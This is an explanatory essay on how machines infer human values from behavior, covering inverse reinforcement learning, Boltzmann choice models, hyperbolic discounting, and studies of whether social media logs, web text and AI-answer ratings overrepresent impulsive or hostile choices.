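# Inferring Human Values from Data That Overrepresents Impulsive Behavior

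## How does a machine infer what people value, and where do impulses come in?

Value learning is any method by which a machine infers what people value from data about them. Video recommendation programs depend on it, as does the training of chatbots on users' ratings. Most of the data record ordinary behavior, some of which people regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who sits in front of a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them before noticing. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it. With salad, that would probably be fine. With chips, the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved them and wants more or was hoping someone would move the bowl elsewhere.

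The host is inferring what economists call a revealed preference, which is the preference an observer attributes to a person by assuming that people choose what they want. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person finds X at least as good as Y if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. The choices yield a stable ranking only if they are consistent with one another, and they can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to impulse. In the encyclopedia's example, Erna politely declines the last apple in a friend's fruit basket but would take an apple if there were also an orange.

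Economists and philosophers disagree about what such a ranking describes. Behaviorists hold that preferences are just patterns in what people choose, so the host can't have missed a hidden wish, though the guest's choices may still contradict each other (eating every chip within reach, say, but never buying any). Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, which a person's choices may not match. The worry that a machine will mistake an impulse for a value assumes the mentalist view, at least for practical purposes.

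### Working backward from choices

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much an agent values it. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and finds a policy by trying actions and gradually learning which behavior earns more reward. The reward is easy to write down in chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is often unclear what reward to write down, even for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works from behavior back to reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The largest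 published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery. Route choice is a relatively easy case because few people are tempted to take a route against their better judgment.

Ng and Russell's formulation depends on the assumption that the observed behavior is optimal. A program can infer rewards from behavior only by assuming a rule for how rewards produce behavior, here called the behavioral model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats this rule as part of the problem statement, because an algorithm has nothing to invert until someone specifies it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *The Inversion Problem* (2023) offers sonar as a comparison. A submarine's instruments record how long a pulse of sound takes to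 return. The crew can convert that time into a distance only if they know the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If they use the wrong salinity, they will get the wrong distance even from a perfect recording.

Strict optimality is too brittle a rule for people, since a single wrong turn would rule out the driver's true reward function. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely and mistakes are random noise:

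P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose chips are worth 2 to the guest and salad 1. With β = 1, the guest takes chips about 73 percent of the time, and with β = 3, about 95 percent. At β = 0, the guest is equally likely to choose either, and as β grows, the chance of mistakenly choosing salad approaches zero.

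An IRL program uses this formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. If the guest takes chips over salad nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, equals β times the difference in reward. With β set to 1, the reward for chips is 2.2 units higher than for salad; with β set to 2, it is only 1.1 units higher. The choices determine the difference in reward between options, but its scale depends on how error-prone the program assumes the guest to be. When actions have later consequences, the same formula applies with R replaced by the total of present and expected future reward.

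This formula appears nearly everywhere in the field. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning; it underlies a leading family of IRL methods and the preference model that developers use to train chatbots on human ratings. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it more broadly, treating demonstrations, comparisons, praise, punishment, and even switching a robot off as approximately rational choices from a set of options. Often nobody states the set, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may guess it wrongly. The same handful of chips means something different depending on whether the designer assumes the guest was choosing between chips and salad, between another chip and stopping, or between the bowl and a conversation across the room.

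The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, and the worse a mistake is, the rarer it must be. A mistake that someone makes nearly every time is therefore almost impossible under the rule. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If this person smokes on 95 occasions out of 100, the formula with β = 1 assigns smoking a value about 2.9 units higher than not smoking. It also predicts the person's future smoking very well, which makes the misreading hard to notice.

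### What makes a choice impulsive

From here on, an impulsive choice is one that a person makes quickly or under temptation and would not endorse after reflection. A reflective preference is what the person prefers after considering the matter calmly and with relevant information. By this definition, someone who gives in to temptation and eats the whole bowl, but is glad of it after thinking it over the next day, has not chosen impulsively.

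Hyperbolic discounting is a standard mathematical model of temptation, which Evans and colleagues illustrate with money. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person prefers to wait for the $110, but by the thirtieth day has switched back to the $100. The model multiplies a reward delayed by t days by 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steeply value falls. If k = 0.2, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 92, so the person takes the $100. From 30 days away, the values are 100/7, about 14.3, and 110/7.2, about 15.3, so the person prefers the $110. With these figures, the preference switches five days before the first payment is due.

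The reversal comes from the shape of the hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, so a one-day wait matters a lot today but hardly at all a month ahead. If value instead fell by the same fraction every day, moving both payments back by a month would shrink them in equal proportion and leave their order unchanged. A machine would record that the person took the $100 on the day, but unless somebody had asked, it would have no record that they preferred the $110 during the month before. A later section takes up the philosophical question of why the calmer preference should count for more.

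Speed is easy to measure, but it is an unreliable sign of impulse because people also choose fast when they like one option much better than the other. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* with two imaginary experimenters who test whether people intuitively favor ale or bourbon. One happens to stock ales that most people prefer to the bourbons, and records quick choices of ale. The other stocks better bourbons and records quick choices of bourbon. Each would conclude that people intuitively favor the drink they chose quickly, when the difference in speed came from which ales and bourbons were in stock. In *Commentary: Fairness is intuitive*, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) criticize a paper by Cappelen and colleagues that took quick fair decisions as a sign of intuition. They argue that a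 fast choice need not be intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast.

Even a truly automatic choice isn't necessarily impulsive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had practice and their surroundings are predictable. People can also regret slow choices, such as lighting a cigarette after looking at it for ten minutes.

Much of the literature calls fast, automatic choice "system 1" and slow, deliberate choice "system 2". These are modeling devices, and the discussion below does not assume that the brain has two such parts. Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose the terms "for evocativeness", and they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of related work by the economist Amanda Agan and coauthors, nobody can know for certain what someone truly wants,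 so these researchers also use considered decisions as a proxy.

### A skewed sample and a wrong behavioral model

A machine that learns people's values from their behavior can get those values wrong because its sample contains too many impulsive moments, or because its behavioral model is wrong about how the sampled behavior relates to values. Discussions of the subject often conflate these two problems.

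Suppose a woman makes ten decisions about food in a week. Seven times she is calm and picks salad, and three times she sits beside an open bowl of chips and eats them. A device logs each salad once but logs every handful of chips, ten each time, so it ends up with 30 records of chips and seven of salad. From these records, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 puts chips ahead by about 1.5 units. The error here comes from the sample, and reweighting it so that each decision counts once puts salad ahead by about 0.8 units.

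Now suppose she takes a job in an office full of snacks, so that eight of her ten weekly decisions happen beside an open bowl and end in chips. If each decision is counted once, the sample represents her week accurately. The formula still puts chips ahead, by about 1.4 units, although she wants salad exactly as much as before. This time the error comes from treating choices made beside the bowl as if the bowl had no effect. A larger sample would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this problem with a fictional "smart pantry" that is meant to learn its owner's preferences and restocks the kitchen according to what the owner eats. The owner has been keeping a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise with temptation, and the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones.

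In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) also emphasize misreading. They argue that algorithms that learn preferences from behavior fail when psychological biases affect the choices. The two errors interact, though not symmetrically. A program that correctly models how an open bowl affects people could still learn a good deal from a skewed log, though less precisely, as long as the log included some calm moments, whereas even a perfect sample wouldn't correct a program that models this effect wrongly. A surplus of impulses is therefore most harmful when the behavioral model doesn't account for impulses, as is the case with the plain Boltzmann rule.

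In what follows, a sample is skewed, or has "too many" impulsive choices, if they make up a larger share of it than of the choices people actually make. This definition leaves open whether the share in real life is itself larger than people would like.

### Four routes to a skewed sample

Data could overrepresent impulsive behavior because some people produce far more data than others, because people leave more records when they act quickly than when they take their time, because ranking systems spread content that provokes reactions, or because restraint leaves no record.

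The simplest case is people who contribute many records. *Rushes* (2026) is a dataset of 44,226 decisions that 8,167 volunteers, recruited through Xbox, made in story games. As is typical of games, many people contributed a little and a few contributed a lot. A program that counts every record equally learns mostly about the heavy contributors. This skews the sample toward impulse only if they are more impulsive than everyone else, which needs separate evidence.

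Records of fast behavior can outnumber records of slow behavior in a single person's data. Ten minutes of flicking through short videos may leave a hundred records, while ten minutes with one long article may leave only one. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) asserts that behavioral signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, especially in high-volume settings. Agan, Davenport and colleagues write more cautiously in *Automating Automaticity* that much of the behavior measured online "might be quite automatic", but automatic behavior is not necessarily impulsive.

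Ranking affects what people see before they choose anything. Many services rank content by predicted engagement, measured by signals such as clicks, replies and session length. According to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), this favors emotionally charged or divisive material that captures attention immediately. People's reactions to what they see then become data for the next ranking. This loop changes people's choices as well as the record of them, so reweighting the records afterwards can't recover what people would have done with a different feed.

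Restraint is the hardest of the four to see. A person who decides not to open an app leaves no engagement data that evening. Kleinberg and colleagues include this decision in their model of engagement, in which the considered self decides whether to visit a platform at all. They also remark that users who publicly announce they have deleted their accounts are often those with the highest engagement. Such a user's log would show months of heavy use followed by one deletion.

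### Logs, text and ratings

How much each route matters depends on the kind of data. Behavioral logs, one of three kinds that recur in later sections, are machine records of actions such as clicks, watch time and purchases. An entry in *Rushes* is unusually complete because it includes the option the player picked, the options the player passed over and the time taken in milliseconds. Without the passed-over options, a program has to guess what the person was choosing between, a weakness that Jeon and colleagues identified. All four routes can affect logs, and ranking affects them most directly.

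Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict words from web text such as posts, comments and articles. This text doesn't come with a list of the writer's options, and it usually doesn't show how long the writer took. A furious reply and a letter revised for a week both reach the model as strings of words. In this kind of training, anything the model learns about writers' values comes from learning to predict their sentences, not from fitting a reward function to them. The obvious concerns are that prolific authors are overrepresented and that the text doesn't record when people thought about replying and didn't.

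Ratings of AI answers fit the two-option formula most closely, because the rater sees both options and picks one. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public example, the French government's site for collecting French-language prompts and votes on the answers of competing language models. Lack of restraint is less of a problem when someone has come to the site to give a judgment, but haste is still possible. According to the project's documentation, voters may favor longer or more confident answers, or ones with more emojis, even when the information is about equally good. They may also see answers that arrive sooner as more reliable.

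## Do behavioral logs record impulses more than considered choices?

A click log doesn't show which clicks people would stand by the next day. To find out, researchers have to compare the log with other evidence, such as choices people made with time to think, survey answers, or limits people set on their own use. Logs often differ from these measures, though impulse is only one possible reason.

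### Choosing movies against the clock

Agan and colleagues look at one automatic tendency in particular, that of favoring people of one's own race, gender or religion. Their model describes a user going down a list of posts. Each post has a utility u, meaning what it is worth to the user on careful consideration, and the user either clicks on it or scrolls past. If nothing else mattered, the chance of a click would follow the two-option Boltzmann formula, with β = 1 and scrolling past worth 0. Agan and colleagues add a discount, b, for posts by people outside the user's group:

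P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b)))

For posts from the user's own group, b is 0. For other posts, b is larger when people choose fast than when they choose slowly. Suppose a post is worth 2. If it comes from the user's own group, the user clicks on it 88 percent of the time. If it comes from outside, and b is 0.1 in slow settings and 0.5 in fast ones, the user clicks 86 percent of the time when choosing slowly and 73 percent when choosing fast. A program that knows nothing about b would take the 73 percent to mean that the post is worth only 1. (The formula makes sense only for posts that people like. When u is negative, the discount makes a click on an outsider's post more likely.)

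The model predicts that a recommender will favor the user's own group more if it learns from hurried choices. To test this, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people from the online panel Prolific to choose four movies from a pool of 42. Each movie came with a real review under an invented name, randomly assigned to suggest the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers told some participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty. The clock seems to have added pressure, since one participant wrote that it brought back the stress of playing a Zelda video game.

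Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 points more likely to do so, which could be due to chance. To support the theory, the gap between the two conditions must be reliable, but a gap of 1.7 points is hard to detect in an experiment of this size. Agan and colleagues registered two larger experiments in 2025, with 1,600 people in each, and calculated that even then the smallest gap they could expect to detect was 2.1 points. In the second of their original experiments, with 753 white men, the preference was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, and the model predicts a larger preference with the rush.

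One of the registered experiments keeps the five-minute limit and the other cuts it to one minute, because the team doesn't know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results. Agan and colleagues released the original paper in 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research's working paper series.

They also trained one recommender only on rushed participants' choices and another only on unrushed participants' choices, then used both to rank movies for the same held-back group of people. In the first experiment, the recommender trained on rushed choices ranked movies recommended by the viewer's own group 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the other recommender. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices themselves had shown no reliable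 bias.

Agan and colleagues explain this second result by how a recommender processes its data. It averages over people and movies with the same recorded features, which removes much of the random variation, and then ranks the movies by predicted clicks. Ranking ignores the size of the differences, so a small difference in predicted clicks can move a movie several places. Any system that ranks things can magnify a slight bias in this way. But a recommender will also turn an accidental difference in its training data into a consistent difference in ranking, so the 3.3-place difference is weak evidence that the hurried men were biased at all.

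### News Feed and friend suggestions

For evidence from a real service, Agan and colleagues turned to two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported more deliberation over friend suggestions on all nine of the measures used, though the overall difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much answers ordinarily vary from one to the next.)

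In the US audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom while an assistant went through the first 60 posts in each News Feed and noted each poster's apparent race. Users rated these people's posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed placed those from their own racial group 1.19 places higher. The gap remained when Agan and colleagues excluded posts by the user's family. In People You May Know, which they tested with 436 users, they found no such gap and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

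The India audit, which compared Hindus with Muslims among 200 users, had similar results. News Feed placed posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but with so few users the true gap could have been as large as 0.84.

The model predicts this pattern. However, the two programs differ in much more than the speed of the behavior they learn from, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, and outsiders can't see how either works. The audits also held different things constant. Users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar the person was, which isn't a preference.

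A smaller part of the US audit comes closer to comparing a log with considered choices. Assistants recorded the last ten News Feed posts that each of 104 users had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9 percent of these, compared with 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7 percent of the ten posts users said they most wanted to see. So these users' recent behavior favored their own racial group considerably more than their ratings did. The feed's ranking accounts for part of this, because people can react only to posts they see. Politeness may also contribute, since someone may be happy to like every photo a cousin posts without wanting to see more of them.

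### Angry tweets

A feed may be angry simply because its owner chose to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate that choice from the effect of ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

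The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the political opponents of the reader or the tweet's author ("out-group animosity"), by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt angrier and thought worse of the other side after reading the algorithm's picks. Both sets of tweets came from the same person's account, so the choice of whom to follow doesn't fully explain these differences.

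When participants said which tweets they wanted, the results were less one-sided. Overall, they valued the algorithm's picks slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political picks less, by 0.18. A system that learns from engagement therefore doesn't mainly show people tweets they wish they hadn't seen. But judging by these answers, its predictions improve very little on simply showing the latest posts from accounts that people chose to follow.

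The algorithm does much better when measured by time spent. Twitter's own experiments found that people stay longer with the algorithmic timeline than with the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks raised their engagement. Revealed and stated preferences therefore conflict for political tweets, and for tweets in general they give different estimates of how much the algorithm helps.

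Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline built from stated preferences. They took the 20 or so tweets that each participant had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the other side were removed, and hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side were removed, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

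This conflicts with the Facebook audits, in which people's ratings favored their own group less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's political side may be partly a considered preference, not only a reflex like the one Agan and colleagues describe. That seems plausible, since people who are uneasy about favoring their own race may not be uneasy about favoring their own party. If they are right, a machine can't treat every sign of partisanship in a log as an impulse to correct.

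The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included any. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets from a single moment. Over a longer time, the algorithm influences whom people follow, so it has some effect even on the chronological tweets.

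### Likes, follows and replies

Behavioral logs mix actions that take very different amounts of thought. Agan and colleagues asked 576 adults how carefully they considered various actions on social media, streaming services and shopping sites, and found wide differences even within the same kind of service. The TikTok ranking formula that the New York Times reported in 2021 added together predictions of whether a person would like a video, whether they would comment on it, and how long they would let it play. It made no apparent allowance for the fact that commenting takes more thought than letting a video play, which takes hardly any.

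Agan and colleagues propose using the difference between more and less deliberate actions to correct for bias. For example, people might favor their own group by 12 points in how often they let a video play and by 8 points in how often they comment. If survey evidence suggests that the first behavior is twice as biased as the second, the 4-point difference is the bias in commenting, and subtracting it from 8 leaves 4 points that reflect what people want. The full procedure estimates the bias separately for each type of content. It depends on knowing how much more biased one action is than the other, and on the more deliberate action being the better guide to what people want to see.

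Replies on X (formerly Twitter) are a problem for that second assumption. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024. They asked each user how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to identify which of these values posts expressed. They then compared all the posts from accounts a user followed with the ones that X promoted into the "For You" feed.

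The researchers measured how closely two rankings of values matched using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. On average, then, the algorithm favored posts expressing values that people ranked low. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats but slightly above zero for Republicans.

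To explain this, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds. Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans for likes, and 0.41 and 0.28 for reposts. Replies hardly fit (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). In code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm counts the replies as interest, and it then shows them more posts of the same kind.

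The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of people's own engagement covers 961 events from 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of those events, about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university institute that helped fund the study, goes further, reporting that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The correlations for likes and reposts, which make up the other 93 percent of the events, indicate the opposite.

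Even if the loop exists, it needn't involve impulses. A person may spend ten minutes writing a careful reply to a post they think is false, and be glad the next day that they wrote it, without wanting to see 20 more such posts. Michael Bernstein, the X study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that people engage with posts "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it". A program that counts both as requests for more has the wrong behavioral model, even if the people in its log were calm. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found a different mismatch that needn't involve impulses either. Re-ranking participants' feeds by the values they had chosen produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

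Following an account is probably the most informative deliberate action in these logs. People rarely do it, it commits them to seeing more from the same source, and in the X study it matched their values. Sending a friend request and subscribing to a channel are similar. Such choices can still lead people to unwholesome content. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube in which viewers often reached politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations.

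These deliberate actions are also rare compared with passive ones. In the day that Epstein and colleagues recorded, 1,023 people viewed posts 31,536 times, while the researchers could analyze only 961 likes, reposts and replies. A system that learns from views and lingering has far more data than one that learns only from deliberate actions, and the extra data come from the behavior that involves the least thought.

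### Hiding hostile posts

If people can't help reacting to hostile posts, hiding those posts should reduce their engagement without making them worse off. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on engagement with a browser extension that 742 people installed. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen part of the group. It treated a post or comment as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten readers would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid about 7 percent of what these users would have seen.

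Their engagement fell slightly. An index combining time spent, posts, reactions, clicks and similar measures dropped by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent. The users' own posts and comments also became less toxic. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. They may have gone there out of habit, or because they missed something the extension had hidden.

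Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out whether lower engagement meant people were worse off. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The researchers then asked how much participants would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. There were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which would mean they disliked reading it. They asked for no more money to read a post with swearing than to read a tamer version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining.

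The extra clicks on the hateful post are the ones in this experiment most likely to be impulsive, because people seem to have opened the comments out of curiosity but wanted more pay to read such posts again. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, on seeing one, can't resist reading the comments and perhaps replying. Showing this user more toxic posts would raise their engagement and make them worse off, which can also happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement. The clicks on the post with swearing look more like ordinary enjoyment, but a log would record both kinds of click as a person opening the comments on a rude post.

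### Are survey answers the distorted measure?

Most of this evidence against logs relies on asking people what they want. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more, partly because answering has no consequences for the person and people may give answers that make them look good. On this view, someone who asks for less angry content but then clicks on it does want it, and asked for less to look good.

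Some of the evidence supports the objection. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* reports that when young adults described an ideal news feed, their judgments partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. Those are opinions about society, which may differ from what the same person wants to read. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian service similar to TikTok. Users saw 27 percent less toxic content and used the service 35 percent less, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. If the ranking algorithm had simply been pushing toxic posts on people who didn't want them, users would be expected to lose interest in those posts once the algorithm was removed.

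People may also get something from hostile posts that they don't think to mention in a survey. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 users and used an extension like the earlier one to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness increased, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds came mostly from peers, which suggests that the extension had also hidden part of their social life. Symptoms aren't the same as preferences, but these users' clicks on hostile posts probably reflect more than weak self-control.

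The idea that people answer surveys to look good fits the other results less well. Milli and colleagues' participants said they wanted tweets from their own side and didn't ask for fewer attacks on the other side. People trying to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to answer that way. Agan and colleagues asked 50 of their Facebook users what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned race. Users would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts to hide a racial preference.

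People will admit to temptations when asked directly. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers trained one recommender on each set of ratings and tested both in an experiment with 6,488 new participants. When the recommenders picked different articles, 52 percent of participants chose to read the one that matched actual wants, and 40 percent chose the one that matched ideal wants. Everyone then had to read the article recommended to them, whatever they had chosen. Those given the article based on actual wants enjoyed it more, while those given the one based on ideal wants felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent.

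These later judgments are survey answers too, so they can't fully rebut someone who distrusts surveys. But the ratings of ideal wants did predict how strangers would feel after reading an article, and the ratings of actual wants, also from a survey, predicted what others would click on. The two questions seem to have measured real but different things.

Comparing one kind of behavior with another avoids the problem of surveys. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman analyzed four months of records from an online DVD rental service. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action movies. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the "should" film first. The rentals recorded what customers had planned to watch, and the returns suggested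 what they felt like watching at the time. A program that learned only from the returns would have missed the documentaries' appeal, although it would have correctly learned that people kept putting them off.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own future phone screen time, and use fell substantially. Someone who sees nothing wrong with their use has little reason to restrict it in advance, so setting a limit suggests that the person disapproves of some of their own use. The economists also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that this reduced use by 56 minutes a day. Part of the reduction lasted after the payments ended, which suggests that the use was partly habitual.

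Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That is a large share for any system that treats time spent as a sign of value, though people would presumably stand by the rest of their use. The estimate doesn't establish that logs are skewed toward impulse, because we would also need to know how often the same people give in to temptation when no device is recording them.

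## Does web text overrepresent impulsive people and moments?

People have to write web text, so a skew toward impulsive people and moments is less obvious there than in behavioral logs. Nobody seems to have tested for this skew directly. To test for it, researchers would need a sample of documents from a training corpus (the text a language model learns from) and a way to find out whether each author still stood by what they wrote.

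*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It measures the style of text from several fields to explain the apparent personalities of models trained on it. It uses the frequency of commands as a proxy for extraversion, long and complex sentences for conscientiousness, and swings in emotional tone between sentences for neuroticism. None of these measures impulsivity, since a carefully written novel can also have large swings in tone and a drunken rant can also contain very long sentences.

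The evidence for a skew is therefore indirect. It concerns who posts most, how mood affects what people write, and what they later take back. Much of it is about hostility, because software can detect hostility in text. But hostility is a poor measure of impulsiveness. Many people mean their insults, and many things people write on impulse, such as a boast or a confession, are polite.

### Who writes the comments

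A minority of users produces most social media content. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the quarter of US adults on TikTok who post the most produce 98 percent of the group's public videos, while the typical user seldom or never posts. Pew earlier found a similar imbalance on Twitter.

Whether this skews a corpus toward impulse depends on what the heavy posters are like. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) studied whether they are more hostile, using 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote half of the comments. Those in the top 1 percent wrote, on average, 24 to 31 times as many as the average commenter, depending on the subject.

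Kim and Noh used a language model to sort a sample of the comments into civil, uncivil (rude or insulting) and hateful (demeaning to a social group). Among the least active 40 percent of commenters, 33 percent of comments were uncivil and 6 percent hateful. Among the most active 1 percent, the figures were 45 and 15 percent. Naver didn't personalize its lists of most-read stories, so ranking is a less likely explanation here than on Twitter.

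A rough calculation suggests how much unequal posting would affect a corpus. About 57 percent of the comments by the most active tenth of commenters were hostile, meaning uncivil or hateful. If this group writes half of all comments, and everyone else writes as the least active commenters do, then 48 percent of all comments are hostile. Weighting each person equally would lower this to 41 percent. Unequal posting makes these comment sections noticeably more hostile, but they would still be quite hostile without it.

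Data from Reddit gives less support to the idea that heavy posters are worse. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) used a Google classifier to score the toxicity of 18 months of comments. It counted an account as abusive if any of its comments scored above 0.9 out of 1 for severe toxicity. These accounts were only 3.1 percent of the total but wrote a third of all comments. Nearly all of their comments were harmless, and toxic comments made up only 0.8 percent of all comments on the site.

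People who post more have more chances to post something toxic, so these figures don't by themselves show that prolific people are nastier. Suppose every comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being severely toxic, whoever wrote it. Someone who wrote 500 comments would have a 39 percent chance of posting at least one severely toxic comment, compared with 0.3 percent for someone who wrote three. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much people posted and toxic behavior. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), a comparison of conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, also found no strong positive correlation between how often users posted and how toxic their posts were on average.

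*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 Americans in all. On average, participants thought that about 41 percent of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, when the actual figure was 3.1 percent. But in the study that also asked how much of Reddit's content came from these accounts, the average guess was 38 percent, close to the true 33 percent. People seem to have judged the share of content fairly well while greatly overestimating how many people produced it. A program would make a similar mistake if it treated every comment as the view of a different person.

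The size of the toxic minority depends on the cutoff, however. Lee and colleagues reanalyzed the Reddit data and found that 13.9 percent of accounts had posted something severely toxic with a cutoff of 0.8, and 33.1 percent with a cutoff of 0.5. By the lower cutoff, then, posting something toxic at least once in 18 months is fairly common.

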